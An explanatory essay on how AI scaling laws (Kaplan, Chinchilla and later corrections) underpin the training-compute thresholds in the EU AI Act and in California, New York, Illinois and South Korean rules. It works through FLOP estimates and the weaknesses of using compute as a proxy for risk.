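# When fitted scaling curves broke and what that means for compute-threshold rules

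## How a compute threshold relies on a fitted curve

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and that amount is a fairly good guide to how well the model will perform. Developers therefore train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to estimate how well a model from a training run thousands of times larger would perform. The fitted formulas are called scaling laws, but they summarise past measurements and may not hold for the next one.

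Lawmakers now rely on the same regularity when they set compute thresholds. These are amounts of training computation above which a law imposes duties on the developer or presumes that the model is risky. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). Such a threshold makes sense only if more training computation goes with more danger, and the argument that it does starts with the scaling laws.

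### Counting the operations

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It computes this prediction using a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts tokens in batches of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. A single arithmetic step on such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model.

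A compute threshold limits the total number of operations used in training, not their speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. Reaching 10^25 operations in that week would take about 53,000 of these chips, all running at peak speed. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimates that 10^25 operations would cost roughly $10 million and 10^26 roughly $104 million, at 2024 prices.

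Nobody has to watch the chips to get the figure. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an estimate that needs only the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The computer first multiplies nearly every parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. D counts a token every time the model reads it. The formula leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of text the model handles at once, but this part is small for large models reading passages of ordinary length.

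DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a good worked example because it lands almost exactly on the European line. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters but sends each token through only 49 billion of them, a design known as a mixture of experts. Idle parameters perform no arithmetic, so the usual practice, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) also follows, is to put only the active ones into the formula. The model trained on 33 trillion tokens:

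6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 3 percent below the 10^25 threshold. (Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, which is 33 times too high.) The figure covers only the first stage of training, and later stages that added a little over 3 percent would put the model over the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) accept estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so the count, though easy to make, does little to show whether a model this close to the threshold exceeds it.

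### Three places to spend compute

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied collection of text. Post-training follows, and much of it now consists of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model receives a reward for good answers or completed tasks and training adjusts its parameters to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference, and the computation this takes is inference compute.

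The classic scaling laws describe pretraining. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that a threshold should count pretraining alone, partly for that reason and partly because later training was usually only about 1 percent of the total. The European rule counts both pretraining and later training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds leave out inference compute altogether. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra inference compute.

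### The curve and its straight line

The curves directly predict pretraining loss. At each position in a text it has not seen before, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of about 2.08, and raising that probability to 1/7 lowers the loss to about 1.95. Some papers call this quantity log-perplexity.

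Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed a power law, meaning a formula of the form

L = a / C^b

with a and b fixed by the data. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b × log C, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. This is why scaling plots use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications: the step from 10^24 to 10^25 is as wide as the step from 10^25 to 10^26. A power law, which on ordinary axes drops steeply and then seems to level off, becomes a line that anyone with a ruler can extend.

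Kaplan and colleagues estimated a shallow slope, with b at about 0.050 for optimally allocated compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. A loss of 2.00 would fall to 1.78, then to 1.59 after another tenfold increase. They saw no sign of the line bending at the top of their range, but wrote that it must eventually flatten because the loss cannot fall to zero.

Developers use the curve to predict performance from compute, while a regulator starts with a level of performance that seems worrying and estimates how much compute a model needs to reach it. Because the slope is shallow, a small error in predicted loss becomes a large error in estimated compute. With Kaplan's exponent, a prediction that misses the loss by 5 percent misses the corresponding compute by a factor of about 2.7. A fit that looks excellent to an engineer can therefore leave a regulator with considerable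 doubt about where to set the threshold.

An estimate's accuracy also depends on where it falls on the curve. Estimating a value between measured points is interpolation, and the measurements on either side keep the error small. Extrapolation goes outside the measured range, where only the formula determines the curve. Two formulas can agree closely on every small run and still give different predictions for larger ones.

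When Meta planned Llama 3, it extrapolated to 3,800 times the compute of its largest scaling run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports scaling runs of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, which Meta used to estimate the best model size for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The optimum on the fitted curve was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

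The 10^26 FLOP threshold also began as an extrapolation. It appeared in a United States executive order of October 2023, since revoked. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to have passed 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's compute. Anyone who expected particular dangers above the threshold was therefore reasoning about models that did not yet exist. The largest training runs have probably passed it since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

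### From compute to risk

Loss is not harmful in itself, so an argument from a FLOP count to a danger needs several steps. Heim and Koessler describe these steps as correlations between compute and loss, loss and capabilities, and capabilities and risk. Because none of the three is perfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. The second correlation is better split into two links, from loss to test performance and from test performance to ability outside the test, because doing well on a test is different from being able to do the task elsewhere. The argument then has four links.

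A formula describes the link from compute to loss, but the next link, from loss to task scores, is less reliable. These scores usually come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a known way of marking them. Meta's researchers observed that existing scaling laws typically predict only next-token loss, so they had to build a second fit to predict the share of questions a model gets right from the probability it gives to correct answers. This worked well on the science questions they tried. On other tasks, though, researchers have seen scores get worse as models grew, or jump after a long flat stretch.

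No comparable formula connects scores with real-world capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in actual use. In one study it cites, an AI agent could produce working code, but people had to spend considerable effort fixing it because the documentation, formatting and quality fell short of what a real project needs.

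The last link, from capability to risk, depends heavily on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, how able they are, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and whether hospitals, banks and governments can absorb an attack or a failure. The same model could therefore be more dangerous in one year than in another, even if its parameters stay the same.

Each link in this chain weakens the correlation between compute and risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links is linear with a correlation of 0.9, which would be very high, and that each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlations would then multiply, so compute would correlate with risk at about 0.66.

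Epoch AI has, in effect, measured the first two links together. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores and tested the method on models whose compute it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the European threshold, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above it. The test was favourable because Epoch AI compared only models that used compute about equally efficiently.

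A rule triggered by compute skips every middle link in the chain. The developer adds up the FLOP, and if the total is over the threshold, the duties begin. Nobody needs to measure the loss, run a benchmark or study what the model does in practice. The advantage is that a developer can calculate the compute before training starts, and the company renting out the chips can check it, whereas capabilities can be observed only once the model exists. But the trigger would not detect a failure in the middle of the chain, such as a change in the relation between loss and capability, because the FLOP count would stay the same.

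### Ordering, location and stability

A threshold requires the fitted curve to meet three conditions, but the whole curve does not have to be right. A curve can meet one condition and fail another.

Ordering means that models trained with more compute are more capable. If it holds, a compute threshold set at any level will have the stronger models above it and the weaker ones below, even if the curve bends sharply. Ordering fails when a model with less compute is more capable than one with more. Epoch's factor of 2.2 suggests that this will happen often among models trained with similar amounts of compute and rarely among models whose compute differs a hundredfold.

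Location means that the worrying capability appears near the threshold. Even if ordering were perfect, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could be in the wrong place. If models became able to give serious help with a cyberattack at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would miss every dangerous model in between. If the ability arrived only at 10^27, the same threshold would burden models that lacked it across a hundredfold range of compute. The shallow slope makes location hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on reading the curve from performance back to compute.

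Stability means that the relation lasts until someone revises the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the unverified assumptions behind the European threshold, along with the assumption that the threshold separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones. Comparing two models gives good reason to doubt that the relation is stable. Llama 3's largest model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came two years later with a quarter of that pretraining compute, and at its highest reasoning setting it beat GPT-5.2, a far stronger model than GPT-4, on standard reasoning tests. On pretraining compute alone, the older, weaker model is above the European threshold and the newer one is below it. Part of the difference comes from RL and long reasoning at inference, and part from better training methods.

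Better methods alone would let increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year, with a central estimate of three. At a factor of three, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about two years. The same tenfold drop would take about 15 months at a factor of six and a little over three years at a factor of two.

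How much of this a rule can tolerate depends on its purpose. If the threshold is only a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, as Heim and Koessler recommend, then rough ordering is enough. The developer of a harmless model that lands above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, and the testing then corrects the mistake. A rule meant to catch one specific danger, such as models that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, needs ordering, location and stability together. A dangerous model that falls below that threshold isn't examined further, and others like it will keep being missed until somebody changes the number.

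## What the compute-threshold laws say

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the extra duties should not apply to it. Developers cannot make this argument in California, New York or Illinois, where any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier model", however capable it turns out to be. European officials can therefore make case-by-case corrections for some models whose compute is a poor guide to their capability, while the American states would have to change the law.

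### The European presumption

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on developers of models "with systemic risk". These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

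It is hard to judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities before it is in use, so Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, shows that the amendments made that month did not change this figure. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some of these could pose systemic risks because of, for example, their reach or the tools and software around them.

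The standard for "most advanced" rises as better models appear, because the European Commission wrote in its July 2025 guidelines that it does not take the term to mean a fixed level of capability. But the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it, so Llama 3's largest model remains above it even though newer models are far more capable.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Because developers reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins, so the notice can arrive before the model exists. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking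 these rules.

With the notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Evidence that the model is less capable than its compute suggests can help. The Commission asks for benchmark results or, if there are none yet, forecasts of them, "for example based on scaling analyses". Promising to add safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

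European law relies on fitted curves in two ways. The general relation between compute and capability supports the presumption, and a developer's own extrapolation can help to overturn it. If that extrapolation underestimates the model's capabilities, the Commission could lift the duties on a powerful model before anyone has tested it. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, which provides some protection against this.

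The word "exceptionally" may become inaccurate. It made sense when nearly every model above 10^25 FLOP was among the best in the world. As the largest training runs grow, more of the models above that threshold will fall short of the most advanced ones, and under the Commission's reading of Article 3(64), their developers would have a good case for release from the systemic-risk classification.

### What goes into the European count

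The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and the Commission's guidelines explain what counts toward the total. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning. They must also count the compute used to generate private training data, even data they discard. If a developer has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. A developer that merges several trained models must count the compute that went into each.

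Developers may leave out the compute they use for safety tests and other evaluations, for failed experiments, and for research that helps only by teaching people better methods. They may also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during RL, and to generate publicly available synthetic data.

The most important exclusion concerns distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger "parent". The parent's training does not count towards the smaller model's total. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a parent, which then uses 200 billion parameters to write each of a trillion tokens of private training text. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing the text takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If training the smaller model takes another 5 × 10^24, its official total is 5.4 × 10^24, a little over half the threshold.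 Yet much of the smaller model's ability may come from the parent's 10^26 FLOP of training. This weakens ordering, because two models with the same official count can have depended on very different amounts of computation.

The Commission describes two ways to estimate the total. One uses the model's design, and for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, it gives the familiar 6 × N × D. The Commission provides no such short formula for a mixture of experts like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose developer has to work out the operations in each training step. The other method starts from the hardware:

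C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

One of the Commission's examples is an image-generating model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilisation, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission assumed the 50 percent figure, and at 40 percent the total would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also covers both methods and points to a need for standard methods, partly because operations are difficult to count in complex designs.

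Developers may also choose another method. The Commission allows a 30 percent margin, so a model with a reported figure between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold. This range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about what models of that size can do.

### The 10^23 line and the one-third rule

Providers of general-purpose models have basic duties on documentation and copyright. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 could be.

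This threshold's derivation is the easiest to follow of any in these laws. The preamble to the AI Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly that many parameters and got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its original examples, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

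Even so, the fit is loose. The largest model in the final set, with 3.8 billion parameters, used the least compute and falls below the line. The exercise also shows only how much compute developers typically use to train models of a certain size. The claim that such models are versatile comes from the preamble, and the Commission did not test it on the eight examples.

The other number applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. They take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP to train, this substitute is ten times stricter than the normal rule.

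The Commission made the rule relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. That doesn't explain why it set the fraction at a third. The guidelines give no measurements to support their "expectation" that this much extra training will change a model significantly. The Commission says that few modifications may currently be large enough to meet the threshold, and its *General FAQ* describes the cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional. A modification that used little compute but greatly increased a model's capabilities would stay below the threshold.

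### The definition in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Under the law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model counts as a frontier model once its training has taken over 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. The total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

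SB 53's definition has no list of exclusions, no margin of error and no rule on synthetic data or distillation, so a developer could reach different totals for the same model in California and in Europe. The law also has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, but a company counts as a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. On a plain reading, this excludes a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model.

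A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments, and report regularly on risks from using its models internally.

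The revenue test exempts small companies from the framework requirement, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Clark estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations costs $104 million, which a company with rich investors and few customers could afford. California would not require such a company to have a catastrophic-risk framework, even if it trained a frontier model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. On Clark's figures, the two thresholds almost coincided at 2024 prices, but they would have diverged as computing became cheaper. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according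 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the law with California's.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same 10^26 definition, counts the same kinds of later training toward the threshold and applies the same $500 million test. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

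Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the 10^26 definition and the revenue test almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that the act adds a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

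Llama 3's largest model and GPT-4 are above the European threshold but below the American one. Officials in the three states cannot designate a dangerous model that falls under 10^26 operations, though California's technology department must recommend updates to the definition every year.

### South Korea and Congress

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. To be covered, a system must also meet criteria on how advanced and how risky it is. Developers of covered systems must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and prepare to respond to safety incidents. A system below the compute threshold is exempt from these duties even if it meets the other criteria.

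US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying systems trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they take part in a federal testing programme. This is a much heavier consequence than having to publish a report, but the threshold is the same.

The table sets out which of the three conditions, ordering, location and stability, each rule needs.

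| Rule | Number | What it triggers | Legal form | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP | Notice, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Presumption the developer can rebut | Ordering and stability; location near the current leading models |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 FLOP, plus certain kinds of output | Documentation and copyright duties | Indicative criterion | Ordering and rough location |
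| EU guidelines, modified models | Over a third of the original compute | Provider's duties for the modifier | Indicative criterion | Location: large changes in capability must begin at about a third |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Model and incident reports; risk framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Definition | Ordering and stability; location as well, if the aim is to catch every model capable of catastrophe |
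| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Definition | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and yearly audits for large developers | Definition | As in California |
| South Korea's decree | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus other criteria | Risk management and incident response | One of several conditions | Ordering and stability |
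| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Over 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Interim definition | Ordering, and location above all models then known |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Over 10^26 operations | Federal testing before deployment | Definition | Ordering, location and stability |

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

European legislators gave a reason for using compute but gave no calculation to support 10^25. *Recital 111*, a European Commission page that reproduces the relevant part of the Act's preamble, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the threshold as an initial one. It also requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk, but cites no evidence that 10^25 meets that standard.

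The Commission said more directly, in a Q&A published in December 2023 just after negotiators agreed on the Act, that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, which it listed as GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Legislators had placed the line just below the best models they knew of. That suits a law whose definition refers to the most advanced models, but it doesn't show that any particular danger begins at 10^25.

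The American threshold originated in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans, safety tests and security measures for any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, so its drafters evidently thought different dangers called for different thresholds. Both were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, and the order gave no reason for either. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

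No model was known to have crossed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. Later state bills used the same number. California's SB 1047 of 2024 paired it with a $100 million cost test, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 kept the figure and the order's wording about integer operations. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature states that the law should follow the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies that are further behind. It gives no technical reason for 10^26, and it acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then need a law of their own. Illinois's bill has no findings section.

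In 2023 the compute threshold served as a warning line for models that nobody had yet built, but models above it probably existed by the time New York and Illinois wrote it into law.

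## Predicting pretraining loss from compute

The link from compute to pretraining loss is the most dependable of the four, and OpenAI has shown how far developers can extend it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss from smaller models, none of which used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted this formula to their results:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

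The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute went into training. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using its early results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, the largest of the small runs used at most 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so the curve held for four orders of magnitude beyond the runs used to fit it.

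OpenAI made its prediction under close to ideal conditions. It trained every model in the same way, using software it had designed to behave predictably at different scales, and measured the loss on a single collection of its own code. But a compute threshold has to cover models from many developers, who use different data and methods. OpenAI also calls the accuracy high without giving the size of the error.

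### A formula for size and data

OpenAI's curve treats compute as a single quantity, but a developer has to decide how much of it to spend on a larger model and how much on more training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled both with a formula that many later papers have adopted:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because several different words can often come next. A / N^α is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

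To fit the formula, researchers train a range of small models and record N, D and the final loss for each. A program starts with guesses for the five constants, compares the losses the formula predicts with the recorded ones, and adjusts the constants until the mismatch stops shrinking. Because the program can get stuck on constants that fit poorly, researchers often run it from many starting guesses.

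In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) fitted the formula to data from Hoffmann's experiments and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, these values give a penalty of 0.081 for size and 0.075 for data, so the predicted loss is 1.97, most of which is the floor, E.

The compute budget limits the product of N and D, through C ≈ 6 × N × D, so a larger model has to train on less text. The best split is where making the model slightly larger would gain exactly as much as the lost text would cost:

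α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

The best model size therefore grows as C^a, where a = β / (α + β). If both penalties shrink equally fast, a is 0.5 and developers should increase model size and training data by the same factor.

### Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size for a given compute budget grows as compute to the power 0.73, leaving an exponent of 0.27 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues later trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and estimated the model-size exponent by three methods. They got 0.50 from the lowest points of many training curves, 0.49 from comparing models trained with equal compute, and 0.46 from fitting a formula for loss directly.

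The difference between the exponents 0.73 and 0.50 has a larger effect as compute grows. With 1,000 times more compute, Kaplan's exponent implies a model 155 times larger (1,000^0.73) but only about 6.5 times more text. Hoffmann's implies 32 times more of both (1,000^0.50). The recommended model sizes then differ by a factor of almost five.

Developers had followed Kaplan's advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but used the same amount of text, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and used slightly less.

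Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP would have only 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent.

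The test was imperfect because Hoffmann and colleagues had also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and the mixture of training text, and they had only two large runs to compare. But the gap was large and in the direction they had predicted, which is good evidence that Gopher was too big for its data.

With Besiroglu's constants, the predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The difference is small, but a run that balanced model size and training data well could have reached 2.00 with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the compute Gopher used.

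### Why 0.73 was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from Kaplan's because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and Kaplan's team had used a single long schedule for all its models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found that it accounted for very little of the difference.

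They first reproduced the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text in each training step. They then made one correction at a time, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. R² measures how well the line fits the points, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| Set-up in Porian and colleagues' experiments | Exponent | R² | Growth in model size for 1,000 times the compute |
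|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method reproduced | 0.835 | 0.999 | 320 times |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.706 | 0.998 | 131 times |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 | 64 times |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 | 52 times |
| Learning rate, batch size and optimiser tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 | 31 times |

Kaplan's team left a language model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into probabilities for the next token, out of the compute count. This made little difference for large models but excluded up to 90 percent of the total compute for the smallest ones. The team also used a warm-up, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, of about 1.6 billion tokens. That was longer than the best training run for many small models, so those models needed extra text to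 complete it.

Both mistakes affected small models most, which tilted the fitted line. An error that changes smoothly with model size can tilt the line and still leave the points close to it, so R² would not have revealed the problem. The reproduction of Kaplan's method had the highest R² even though its exponent was the least accurate.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much the same conclusion by algebra. Kaplan's team had also left embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each input token, out of its parameter count. Pearce and Song removed those parameters from Chinchilla's formula and simulated models in Kaplan's size range, which gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings.

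The two teams rank the causes slightly differently, but both support an exponent near 0.50. Porian and colleagues also found that the loss curve extrapolated well when they tuned every small model, but poorly in their other experiments. Good tuning may partly explain why OpenAI's forecast worked.

### The mistake in Chinchilla's own fit

Chinchilla's direct fit of the formula also had a problem. It gave an exponent of 0.46 with an 80 percent confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have needed some 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues rebuilt 245 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts. They set aside five outliers, fitted the formula again and got an exponent of 0.51, with an interval about 50 times wider.

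The fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants because it averaged its errors over the data points instead of adding them up. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text made the formula worse still, adding about 13 percent to the data penalty at 100 billion tokens.

The faulty constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, which matches Hoffmann's other two methods and what the team used for Chinchilla. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports that another reading of the same chart gave an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. These results support Hoffmann's main advice but not the stated precision.

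A regulator estimating the compute needed to reach a particular loss would have been much further off. At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with compute split optimally between model size and training data, Hoffmann's unrounded constants predict a loss of 1.84 and Besiroglu's predict 1.91. Hoffmann's constants predict a loss of 1.91 at only 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so two fits to largely the same experiments differ by a factor of 14 in the compute needed for the same loss.

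The floor makes this kind of error hard to avoid. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so ten times the compute always cuts the loss by about 11 percent. With Besiroglu's constants, going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP cuts the loss from 1.91 to 1.88, or less than 2 percent. A 1 percent error in predicted loss near the European threshold would then mean a roughly threefold error in compute. With Kaplan's exponent, it would take about a 5 percent error in loss to produce the same error in compute.

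Pearce and Song showed that these two slopes are less contradictory than they look. When they fitted a line without a floor to simulated small models, again leaving out the embeddings, they got a slope close to Kaplan's. Kaplan's straight line described the models his team had trained fairly well, but it predicted the loss of much larger models poorly.

### Where Kaplan expected the laws to fail

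Kaplan and colleagues worked out that their own laws could not all hold indefinitely. Their recipe increased the training text only roughly as C^0.26, where C is compute. At that rate, a separate law they had fitted for loss when text is the limiting factor implied that loss could fall only as C^−0.03. Their main compute law had loss falling faster, as C^−0.050, so at large enough C it would predict a lower loss than the available text could support.

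The two lines cross at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the crossing is at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues thought this estimate could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction, and expected the laws to fail at the crossing or before it.

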